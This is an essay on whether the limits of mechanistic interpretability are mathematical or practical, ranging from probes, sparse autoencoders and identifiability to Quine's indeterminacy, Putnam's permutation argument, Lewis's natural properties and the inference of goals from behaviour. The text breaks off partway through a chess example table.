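# Whether the Limits of Mechanistic Interpretability Are Mathematical or Practical

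## The question and the kinds of evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It holds many numbers called weights, whose values come from training. When it receives an input, it computes layer after layer of further numbers, called activations, until it produces an output. Developers design the training, but they do not write the method that the network ends up using, and they usually do not know what that method is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network learned a method built on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations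 of waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

Explanations of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are still much less complete than that, and researchers disagree about why. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field's shortcomings and call them open challenges "but not fundamental barriers". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scan study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, is more pessimistic. It argues that the evidence does not single out one explanation in the most common interpretability tasks. Both papers could be right about different questions, because whether a limit comes from mathematics or from unfinished work depends on what researchers want to recover and what evidence they may use.

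### The basic tools

A single neuron, which is one number among a network's activations, is a poor place to look for meaning because it often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns or directions across many activations that they take to represent something, such as the colour blue or the Golden Gate Bridge. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

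A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes to predict from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. The probes succeeded, which showed that the activations contained information about the board but not whether the network used it.

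To find out, the researchers intervened, meaning they changed an internal state to see what it causes. They replaced the activation pattern for a black tile on square e4 with the pattern for a white one, and the network began choosing moves that suited a white tile. Other interventions switch a component off (ablation), copy in activations from a different run (patching) or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering).

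Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to name the property in advance. It is an auxiliary network that is trained to turn the activations from one point in the main network into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that make it nonzero. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method gives one economical way of rebuilding the activations without showing that it is the only one.

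A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think produces a given behaviour. It consists of some of the network's components and the connections that carry information between them. In a well-known example, two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another, work together so that the model can continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching components off and observing the behaviour, though more than one circuit may pass this test.

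### What there is to recover

Chalmers classifies interpretability by what is being explained. Algorithmic interpretability is the study of which procedure a network carries out, and representational interpretability is the study of what its internal states stand for. The second kind divides into conceptual interpretability, which covers concepts such as *cat* or *election*, and propositional interpretability, which covers attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. If we count reference separately, there are four explanatory targets.

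An explanation can match a network's outputs and still describe the wrong procedure. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer.

The next question, after the algorithm, is what the internal states represent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that "feature" can mean either the vehicle, which is the internal pattern, or the content, which is whatever the pattern is about. A researcher can find the vehicle and be wrong about the content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the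 property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent. The last condition is needed because, if a state could never misrepresent, there would be no difference between representing a cat and merely reacting to whatever triggers the state.

Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it stands for. In two identical thermostats, one in a kitchen and one in a bedroom, the same internal state stands for the temperature of a different room, and nothing inside either device marks the difference. With language models, the puzzle is more often about categories. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things.

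Beliefs and goals matter most for safety, but identifying them takes more than a list of active concepts. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, Chalmers observes, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition is not enough, since a system may represent a disaster because it believes the disaster has happened or because it wants it to happen. Experiments so far have only partly succeeded in identifying such states. Chalmers discusses work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found a middle layer in the language model GPT-J that was crucial to its placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris. They edited that layer so that the model put the tower in Rome and advised travellers to fly there. Yet the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not bring up the Eiffel Tower. Whether the edited state counts as a belief depends on how inconsistent a belief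 can be.

### What there is to go on

The evidence comes in grades. From the poorest to the richest:

1. Outputs on tested inputs. Benchmarks and trial attacks supply these, always in finite number.
2. The whole input–output function, meaning the output for every possible input. Nobody can collect this for a large model, but an argument may grant it in order to show that further testing would not help.
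3. Weights and activations.
4. Interventions on them.
5. Training history: the data, their order, and the states the network passed through. Two different histories can in principle end in the same weights.
6. The surrounding world, including whatever causes the inputs and whatever the outputs act on.

Behavioural evidence means outputs and nothing else, however many there are. Internal access means the ability to read and change weights and activations.

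In principle, interventions add nothing to a model's complete weights, because someone who has all the weights can calculate the result of any intervention. But interventions add a great deal to recorded activations, which are what many studies analyse. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but some other concept in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. If researchers overwrite the activations and the refusal rate changes, they know that intervening there affects refusal on the prompts they tried. They do not yet know that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. They would need still stronger evidence to say what would have made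 the model refuse a particular request that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

The distinction between behavioural and other evidence is older than mechanistic interpretability. Chalmers traces it to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who asked how one might work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson, in 1973, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while Lewis, a year later, allowed every physical fact about the person. Lewis's version was a thought experiment for human beings because nobody has that knowledge of a brain, but researchers come very close to having it for a neural network.

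### A test for recoverability

Write E(s) for the evidence that a system s yields and T(s) for the true answer to the question about it. Then the target T cannot be recovered from the evidence E if there are two systems s and s′, both possible on the assumptions in force, such that

E(s) = E(s′) but T(s) ≠ T(s′).

If two systems produce the same evidence but differ in the target property, any method that uses only that evidence must return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. More ingenuity or computing power cannot change this. If no such pair exists, the evidence determines the answer, even if nobody can work it out, and the target is identifiable.

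Two short programs illustrate the test. One adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the other computes n(n+1)/2. They return the same result for every whole number n. If E is the whole input–output function and T is the algorithm, the programs have the same E but different T, so no amount of input–output testing can reveal which one is running. Internal access can distinguish them if E also includes the intermediate values. For n = 4, the loop produces 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the formula produces 5, 20 and 10.

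Small changes to the set-up can change whether the evidence determines the target. If only finitely many inputs are tested, even the function is undetermined, since a third program could match the other two up to a million and return zero after that. If the target is just the output for n = 7, behaviour determines it without anyone looking inside the program. Running time might also reveal the loop, which takes longer when n is large, but it is not an output and so counts as extra evidence. Whether a loop that ran downwards, through 4, 7, 9 and 10, would be a different algorithm depends on how finely one chooses to distinguish algorithms. Until someone settles that, T has no definite value to recover.

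*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same point in terms of probability. Let o be everything anyone observes and z something hidden. If p(o) is the distribution of the observations, then any rule q(z | o) linking the hidden thing to the observed ones gives a complete model, p(o)q(z | o). Every such model predicts exactly the same observations, so even someone who knew p(o) perfectly could not tell which model is right. In one of the paper's examples, a thousand recorded cases in an epidemic could mean 10,000 infections of which clinics detect a tenth, or 2,000 of which they detect half. An independent survey that measured the detection rate would help settle which is true, but counting more cases in the same way would not.

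So a claim that something is unrecoverable always depends on assumptions, and one can challenge the claim by challenging them. The claim may also matter less than it seems. When the evidence allows a range of answers, Mukundan and colleagues ask whether the proposed action is justified under all of them, and sometimes it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that when at least one candidate explanation answers every question about the network exactly, asking more questions can shrink the set of explanations that fit but never enlarge it, so asking fewer cannot make an explanation unique.

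A question is underdetermined when several incompatible answers fit all the evidence considered. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact makes any one of those answers correct. The test establishes only underdetermination. In the example of the two programs, there is plainly a fact about which one is running. In other cases, whether such a fact exists is disputed. One example is the argument that one can reshuffle what all the words of a language refer to without changing whether any sentence is true.

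### Four kinds of limit

An attempt at interpretation can fail because the evidence does not determine the answer. The test detects this failure, and only a new kind of evidence or a defensible assumption can resolve it.

Interpretability can also fail when the evidence determines the answer but no one can compute it, or can't compute it fast enough to be useful. Chalmers mentions the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Provably, no algorithm can do this for every program. If some of a system's beliefs or goals depended on whether a computation stops, someone who knew all of its code still could not always work them out.

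An answer can also exist, and a computer might even print it out, but be too long for anyone to take in. Researchers already have, in one sense, a perfect description of every network in its list of weights, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that having this list is far from understanding the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats a shorter description as a better explanation, but concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity and so model human readers poorly.

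The remaining possibility is that the tools are not yet good enough. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), while many of the behaviours people worry about unfold over long stretches of text. This looks like a reason to build better methods rather than evidence of a mathematical limit.

A limit can be mathematical in three senses: the evidence doesn't determine the answer, no algorithm (or no fast one) can find it, or no short description is accurate. A proof of any of these starts from assumptions about which systems are possible, what counts as evidence, how fast an algorithm must be, or how much error an explanation may contain. The claim about length also depends on a fact about people, because a theorem can establish how long the shortest accurate description is, but not whether people can understand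 a description of that length.

The kinds of evidence are easy to confuse in practice. If two runs of a sparse autoencoder on the same network produce different features, the training may have been noisy, or the activations may support both sets of features equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies the first problem as estimation error and the second as non-identifiability. More data and more careful technique will reduce estimation error but will not resolve non-identifiability.

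## The argument that behaviour cannot fix what words refer to

The strongest argument that an interpreter cannot rely on behaviour alone concerns reference. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave it its best-known form in *Word and Object* (1960), with a story about a linguist in the field, and returned to it in "Ontological Relativity" (1968). A short, elementary mathematical proof also shows that all the objects a language describes can change places without changing the truth value of any sentence. The dispute is over how much follows from this proof, especially whether something other than behaviour fixes what words refer to.

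### Quine's linguist

In Quine's story, a linguist is trying to learn a language that no outsider has translated, without help from anyone who speaks both languages. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To check it, the linguist says "Gavagai?" on other occasions and watches whether the speaker agrees. The usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok", and the linguist works out which means yes by repeating people's own remarks back to them and seeing which answer they give.

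Quine allows a lot of behavioural evidence. He defines the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as two sets of stimulation patterns (light falling on the eyes, for instance), those that would prompt the speaker to agree with the sentence and those that would prompt disagreement. The sets include patterns that never occur, so they amount to a whole input–output function for that sentence. Quine deliberately leaves out what happens inside the speaker's head, because people with quite different brains and histories can speak the same language, and he wanted only what they share in public.

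Suppose that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have exactly the same stimulus meaning, although in practice the match would be rough, because villagers might recognise a distant rabbit by a local fly that the linguist has never heard of. The linguist then knows when the sentence "Gavagai" is true, but not what the *word* "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, where a stage is a rabbit during one brief stretch of its life. It might even name the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world, or the property of being a rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is something that fits each description. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one and a stage of one.

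Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" cannot settle whether the word applies to rabbits or to stages of rabbits, because the linguist first has to decide which native phrase means "is the same as". Suppose the linguist points at one rabbit, points at it again a minute later, and the speaker says yes. A translator who takes the phrase to mean "is the same as" will conclude that the word applies to rabbits, since the stage is different a minute later. A translator who prefers stages can take the phrase to mean "belongs to the same animal as", and yes is still the right answer. Likewise, one translator can take "two gavagai" to mean two rabbits, and the other can take it to mean stages of two different animals. No question tests the nouns alone, because the linguist has to settle plurals, articles and the words for identity and number along with them.

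Quine thought that behaviour could settle what some words mean. A word means "not" if adding it turns sentences people accept into sentences they reject, and vice versa, and there are similar tests for "and" and "or". But for the language as a whole, Quine defended a much larger claim, the indeterminacy of translation. He held that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same native sentence into two English sentences that are not even roughly equivalent. The rabbit example does not establish this, because the rival translators agree about when each whole sentence is true and disagree only about what its parts pick out.

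The stage translation is also only an example. Quine describes a few of the adjustments that would keep it consistent with speakers' behaviour, but he does not show that they could be carried through an entire language. For another kind of rival translation, one can prove that the necessary adjustments can always be made throughout the language.

### The permutation proof

An interpretation I of a language has a domain D, the collection of things the language is about. The interpretation assigns each name an object in D and each predicate the objects it applies to. It assigns ordered pairs of objects to a predicate that relates two things, such as "lies in".

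Now let π be any reshuffling of D, which sends each object in D to an object in D so that exactly one object is sent to each. We then define a new interpretation J as follows.

- Each name a refers to π(I(a)).
- Each predicate applies to the π-images of whatever it applied to before. So if a relation R held between d and e under I, it holds between π(d) and π(e) under J, and it holds between no other pairs.

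Every sentence of the language has the same truth value under J as under I. The explanation starts with a simple sentence of the form "a R b".

If the sentence is true under I, then R holds between I(a) and I(b), so by definition R holds under J between π(I(a)) and π(I(b)). Those are the two names' referents under J, so the sentence is true under J. Conversely, if the sentence is true under J, then the pair of new referents must be the image under π of some pair that R related under I. Because π never sends two objects to the same place, that pair must be I(a) and I(b), so the sentence is true under I. The same reasoning covers predicates with any number of places. It also covers identity, since π(I(a)) and π(I(b)) are the same object exactly when I(a) and I(b) are.

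Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of their parts, which have not changed.

The remaining cases are "some" and "all". We can treat the "something" in "something lies in Italy" as a temporary name. By the argument just given, an object d fits the rest of the sentence under I exactly when π(d) fits it under J. Since every object in D is π(d) for some d, some object fits under I exactly when some object fits under J, and every object fits under I exactly when every object fits under J. Longer sentences are built from shorter ones by repeating these steps, so the result holds for the whole language.

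Take a domain with four members, Paris, Rome, France and Italy, and let π send Paris to Rome, Rome to France, France to Italy and Italy to Paris.

| Expression | Under I | Under J |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | France |
| "France" | France | Italy |
| "Italy" | Italy | Paris |
| "lies in" | Paris to France; Rome to Italy | Rome to Italy; France to Paris |

"Paris lies in France" is true under J because "Paris" now refers to Rome, "France" refers to Italy, and the new relation holds between Rome and Italy. "Rome lies in Italy" is true because "Rome" now refers to France, "Italy" refers to Paris, and the new relation holds between France and Paris. "Paris lies in Italy" is still false because the new relation doesn't hold between Rome and Paris. The four names form sixteen sentences of this kind, and the same two are true under both interpretations.

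J interprets "lies in" as a peculiar relation, but a rival interpretation can avoid peculiar relations altogether. If we swap Paris with Rome and France with Italy, "lies in" applies to exactly the same pairs as before. Someone who knew for certain what "lies in" meant, and knew every true sentence in this small language, still could not tell which city "Paris" named. There are 24 ways to reshuffle four objects, and the number grows very quickly with the size of the domain.

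Sher, in *The model-theoretic argument*, points out that identity, "there is something" and statements of number keep their meanings under every reshuffling π. The stage translation, by contrast, changes the words for identity and number along with the nouns. Someone who already understands those words can learn from the pattern of true sentences how many things a speaker recognises and how they are arranged, but not which things they are.

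### Other possible worlds, and other sizes

One might object that the proof relies only on which sentences happen to be true. Speakers also know what *would* make a sentence true in circumstances that never arise, and perhaps that knowledge fixes what their words refer to.

Putnam took up this objection in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Introduce two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose application depends on what the world is like:

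| What the world is like | Cats\* are | Mats\* are |
|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

"On" keeps its ordinary meaning. In top-row worlds, "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true because a cherry is on a tree. In middle-row worlds, it is true because a cat is on a mat. In bottom-row worlds, it is false because no cherry is on a quark. So it is true in exactly the same possible worlds as "A cat is on a mat." The actual world belongs to the top row, so a speaker who used "cat" to mean cat\* would be referring to cherries.

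The general version follows from applying the permutation proof to each possible world separately, with a reshuffling chosen for each. Every sentence then keeps its truth value in every world, so an interpreter could know the exact circumstances in which each sentence would be true and still not know what any name in it referred to.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, had reached a similar conclusion with a more technical argument based on the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. This theorem concerns first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over objects but not over sets of those objects. If a first-order theory in an ordinary formal language has any interpretation that makes it true, it has one whose domain is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a possibly endless list. The theorem applies even to set theory, which includes a proof that the real numbers can't be listed.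 Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this is not a contradiction. In the countable interpretation, the sentence "the real numbers cannot be listed" is true because a list of that interpretation's real numbers exists only outside its domain.

Reshuffling never changes the number of objects, but the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem shows that even the size of an infinite domain is not fixed. In its stronger form, the theorem provides a smaller domain selected from the original one, and every predicate applies as before to the objects that remain. Putnam used this to show that an interpretation with the smaller domain could agree with every measurement anyone could make, including the correct value of each physical quantity at every point of space and time with rational coordinates.

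Putnam then extended the argument from the reference of words to the truth of whole sentences. Mathematicians disagree about whether every set can be built by a certain step-by-step process of definition, a claim they abbreviate as V = L. Kurt Gödel, who introduced the claim, came to think it false. Putnam proved that, for any countable collection of real numbers, the standard axioms of set theory together with V = L have an interpretation that includes it. The collection could be one that encodes all those measurements. So if only theory and measurement fix what set theory is about, and the accepted axioms do not settle V = L, nothing determines whether Gödel was right.

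Button's *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes the permutation version as the easiest of these arguments. That version is also more robust than the one based on the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. A stronger logic avoids that theorem, though Putnam answers that the stronger logic has unintended interpretations of its own. Sher notes that the permutation proof works for any logic whose notion of truth ignores which particular objects are in the domain, and nearly all logics meet this condition.

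### From sentences to behaviour

The proof establishes that the truth values of whole sentences, in the actual world and every other possible world, do not fix what the parts of those sentences refer to. This extends to behaviour only if behaviour bears on reference solely through the sentences a speaker accepts or rejects. A person who is asked for the cat and brings back a cat seems to have given another kind of evidence about what "cat" refers to.

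Putnam's argument can accommodate such evidence if π moves only unobservable things. "Cat" then still applies to cats and "red" to visible red things, so the reinterpretation fits everything the person fetches, touches or points at. But the evidence doesn't fix what words for unobservable things, such as "electron", refer to. The argument extends to "cat" only if the evidence is more limited, and Putnam gets that result by allowing only facts about the speaker's sensations. How many words the argument affects therefore depends on how much contact with the world the interpreter may take as given, and a system whose whole behaviour consists of text provides very little.

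### Whether there is a fact to find

So far the argument establishes only underdetermination. Quine claimed the stronger thesis of indeterminacy. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* defines the radical form of this thesis as covering names and predicates in general, so that no fact makes "London" refer to a city in England rather than a dormant volcano in Africa. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) traces how Quine reached this conclusion from the rabbit examples, an inference called the "argument from below".

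The inference assumes that there are no facts about meaning beyond those the evidence settles, and no theorem proves this. Quine believed it because people learn language from what others publicly say and do. If two translations fit all of that equally well, he thought, there is nothing left for one of them to be right about. If Quine's premise is accepted, the linguist is not ignorant of the correct translation, because there isn't a single correct one. Choosing "rabbit stage" would probably be inconvenient, but it would not be a mistake.

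Without the premise, this is more like the case of the loop and the formula for adding up whole numbers, where one program is running even though we can't tell which from the outputs. The evidence is the same whether reference is underdetermined or indeterminate, so no further experiment of the same kind could decide between the two views, and the choice depends on a theory of what reference is.

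Another objection to the stronger thesis is that it undermines itself. Stating that "London" might refer to a volcano requires using the words "London" and "volcano", and if their reference were indeterminate, it is hard to see what one would have stated. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* develops several versions of this objection and argues that they misdescribe the thesis, in some cases by assuming that it relies on determinate background reference. Even if the objection succeeded, it would not count against underdetermination, which is compatible with every word having a definite referent.

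Putnam meant the argument as a *reductio*, refuting a position by showing that it leads to the absurd conclusion that nobody refers to anything. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, stresses that readers often mistake this conclusion for Putnam's own view. The position he was attacking holds that the world is independent of our theories, that truth is correspondence between words and things, and that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. Putnam avoided the conclusion by holding that a language already has an interpretation once its use is completely specified. On this account, understanding a language means knowing how one would check its sentences, and a speaker who understands English can simply say that "cat" refers to cats.

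That is a major concession, because it ties truth to what people could verify. It is justified only if nothing besides behaviour and theory could fix reference.

### A causal constraint, and "just more theory"

Causation is the obvious candidate for what fixes reference. Cats have played a large causal role in how people use the word "cat", and cherries almost none. If a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use, then causal facts make the shuffled interpretations wrong.

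Putnam had two objections to a causal theory of reference. The smaller one is that the right causal relation is hard to specify, since the main cause of most people's beliefs about electrons may be textbooks. The larger one is that the theory is "just more theory", because it consists of sentences and one can reinterpret sentences.

We can extend the earlier example by adding the word "Paris" itself to the domain and the predicate "causes people to use" to the language. The reshuffling leaves the word alone. Under I, the predicate relates the city of Paris to the word "Paris", and under J it relates Rome to that word. So the sentence "Paris causes people to use the word 'Paris'" is also true under J, where "Paris" refers to Rome and "causes" stands for a different relation. Adding a causal theory to the language therefore rules out neither interpretation. Putnam writes that it would help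 only if "metaphysical glue" already attached the word "causes" to one definite relation.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that this misstates the proposal. For any constraint C, the proposal was that "an intended interpretation must conform to C itself", not that it must make the causal theory come out true. J does not conform, because it assigns Rome to the word "Paris", and Rome is not in fact what causes people to use that word. J also assigns an odd relation to the word "causes", but that makes no difference.

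Putnam can ask what Lewis means by "causes". If Lewis's answer relies on the word having a definite referent, he has assumed what is in dispute. If he offers a further theory to explain the word, Putnam can reinterpret that theory too. Lewis concedes that a defender of determinate reference cannot win under these rules, because every answer uses words and the challenger may question any word. But the defender would lose even after correctly describing the constraint that gives the words in that description their reference, so the loss does not show that reference is indeterminate.

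The charge of begging the question also applies in the other direction. Treating a causal relation as one more sentence to be interpreted assumes that constraints on reference work only by being part of what speakers say or believe. Putnam does hold this: "We interpret our languages or nothing does." Lewis answers that referring isn't just something we do, and that what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to, or even how that gets settled. Lewis seems to be right about this. A kitchen thermostat registers the kitchen's temperature because of where it is, and would do so even if nobody had a theory of thermostats. The permutation proof shows that adding a *description* of a constraint to a theory does not narrow down the theory's interpretations, but it has no bearing on whether the constraint itself exists.

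Sher reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Logicians designed interpretations of this kind to find out which sentences follow from which, so they hold the logical words fixed and let all the others vary. The method can't identify what "cat" refers to because it was designed to ignore that. Sher agrees that a pattern of truth values alone can't fix reference, but argues that a real theory of reference borrows words such as "cause" from other theories in which they already have a use, and that inquirers can later revise those theories in turn. This describes well how people who already speak a language can study it, but it is less useful to Quine's linguist, or to anyone else who has to begin without any interpreted words.

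### Natural properties

Lewis thought that the causal theory often succeeds but that an ordinary description sometimes fixes a referent better, so he did not rely on causation. For example, a detective might use the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This gives the name a referent because the other words in the description already have theirs. A problem arises when someone tries to introduce every word of the language this way at once, as whatever makes the whole theory true. Almost any world with enough objects contains something that makes almost any consistent theory true. Lewis credits this point to M. H. A. Newman's 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell.

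Lewis proposed adding a restriction on the referents themselves. Most classes of things are arbitrary jumbles, but some follow real similarities in the world. These are better candidates for what a word means, or, in Lewis's term, more *eligible*. Eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, and the class of green things is less eligible than either. The class of "grue" things is less eligible still. "Grue" is an invented category that covers green things examined before some date and blue things otherwise. The correct interpretation best balances making what speakers say true with giving their words eligible referents.

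Lewis thought that physics discovers the most eligible properties, such as mass and charge. But people had words for cats and stars long before they had words for quarks. Lewis's answer is that long chains of definition connect cats to the basic physical properties, and that an arbitrary jumble would need a far longer chain. No one has checked this comparison, because no one has written out the definition of a cat in terms of physics.

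The eligibility proposal handles well the interpretations in which a word refers to cherries, trees or quarks depending on what is on what. It is less effective against the one that swaps Paris with Rome and France with Italy. The names still refer to two cities and two countries, and "lies in" keeps its meaning, so eligibility gives no reason to prefer either interpretation. A richer language, with sentences about rivers, populations and dates, would break the tie, because keeping all of those sentences true after the swap would require gerrymandered meanings for more and more predicates. So eligibility works only when applied to a large and detailed body of sentences.

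The eligibility constraint does not rule out Quine's alternatives to rabbits. In a footnote, Lewis allows that rabbit stages, undetached rabbit parts and the scattered whole made up of all rabbits are hardly less eligible than rabbits themselves. Causation does not separate them either, since whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "gavagai", a stage of the rabbit does too. Together, the two constraints remove the wild alternatives but not the mild ones Quine began with. Lewis was untroubled by this and thought that a sensible realist should expect some indeterminacy.

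Other philosophers object to the metaphysics this position requires. Putnam called the talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the position "anti-nominalism" because its defenders hold both that classes are real and that the world itself divides them into natural and arbitrary ones. Shamik Dasgupta argued in 2018 that even if some properties do have this special status, defenders of the position must explain why anyone should care about describing the world in terms of those properties. A similar difficulty arises for reference. One could define a second relation that favours grue-like classes just as ordinary reference favours natural ones, and calling the classes favoured by ordinary reference natural does not by itself explain why that relation is better.

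### Simplicity

An empiricist may object that none of this metaphysics is necessary. Scientists always have more than one theory that fits the data, and they choose the simplest. On this view, "gavagai" means "rabbit" because that translation is short and doesn't change how we translate the words for identity and number, whereas "rabbit stage" requires adjustments throughout the language. The shuffled interpretations are even less simple, because each requires a reshuffling to be specified.

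This is sound advice for a linguist, and Quine gave much the same advice. But simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. Someone who starts from the interpretation I will describe J as "what I assigns, followed by π", which is longer, while someone who starts from J will describe I as "what J assigns, with π undone", and will find I longer. An English speaker finds "'gavagai' applies to rabbits" simple because English has a short word for rabbits. Quine remarks that the linguist assumes the speakers resemble us in this respect. To break the symmetry, the empiricist has to say which vocabulary is the right one for measuring length, and an answer that goes beyond "ours" will look much like Lewis's natural properties.

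How much simplicity can settle also depends on whether there is a fact about what a word refers to. Quine thought there was none, so he regarded the preference for enduring, whole objects as the referents of short words as a sensible policy that the linguist imposed on the language. If there is a fact, the preference is an ordinary inductive assumption. It can then justify a good deal of confidence in the translation "rabbit", just as similar assumptions justify drawing a smooth curve through a set of measurements. Behaviour alone still does not identify the referent, but it does, or nearly so, when combined with an assumption that most people would find hard to doubt.

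### What an interpreter would need to know

A causal theory of reference can be true and still not help someone who has only a transcript. Imagine two speakers who give the same answers to the same questions. One learned the word "Paris" through a chain of speakers and books that leads back to Paris. The other learned it through a similar chain that leads back to a city on a distant planet, about which people say all the same things. If the causal theory is right, the two speakers refer to different cities even though their behaviour is identical, so what they refer to cannot be recovered from behaviour alone. The causal theory, which is the best-known reply to Quine's indeterminacy, therefore confirms the limit on behavioural evidence. It also indicates that information about the speaker's history and surroundings would overcome that limit.

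If Lewis is right about eligibility, an interpreter could in principle work out what a speaker's words refer to without knowing their causal history. The interpreter would need a complete list of the sentences the speaker accepts, a complete description of the world, a measure of naturalness, and a rate at which to trade naturalness against truth, though Lewis admits that this rate is vague. The interpreter would then look for the assignment of referents that best balances naturalness and truth.

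Putnam doubted that looking inside the speaker would settle what words refer to where behaviour could not. Cognitive psychologists of the time often pictured the brain as a computer that represents the outside world in an internal language, called "mentalese". Putnam observed that the program for using this language refers only to what is inside the computer. Someone who knew every rule by which the computer handles its internal symbol for cats would still have to ask what connects that symbol to cats.

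## What looking inside a model adds to its behaviour

Putnam's doubt was about reference. Internal access looks more promising for studying goals and beliefs, because the difference between wanting a result and merely expecting it seems to lie in what a state does inside the system. Such access does help, but some questions about goals and beliefs remain open even when a researcher knows every weight.

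### Three interpreters

Davidson's interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together. If someone says "It's raining" on a dry day, they may be wrong about the weather, or their words may mean something else. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson excluded detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions from the evidence. But he despaired of behaviourism and let the interpreter know which sentences the speaker holds true. That is a fact about the speaker's mind, so the evidence was a little richer than bare behaviour.

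Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. Even this interpreter needs principles for getting from the physical facts to the mental ones. One principle was that Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place. Another was that his beliefs and desires should make his actions reasonable. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

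Chalmers adds a version for machines, which he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and has to work out the network's beliefs and goals. This again requires a theory of what makes a state a belief or a goal. Most existing theories rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Researchers can look for information with probes and test use with interventions. Chalmers notes that theories based on information work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, that theories based on use often leave several interpretations open, and that nobody has a complete theory. Access to a model's internals therefore supplies nearly all the computational facts, but not the theory needed to interpret them.

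### What behaviour leaves open about goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour reveals about goals when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. They use three definitions:

- A policy π gives the action an agent takes in each situation.
- A reward function R assigns each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, which measures how much the agent wants it.
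- A planner p turns any reward function into a policy. All of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity belong to p.

A planner p and a reward function R fit an agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their one-line proof uses the planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π.

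Suppose a chess player picks the worst move in every position, including one with three possible moves, and loses every game. Ignoring draws, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1 to a player who wants to win, and the signs are reversed for a player who wants to lose.

| Move | Chance of winning | Expected reward if the player wants to win | Expected reward if the player wants to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
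| A | 70% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 40% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
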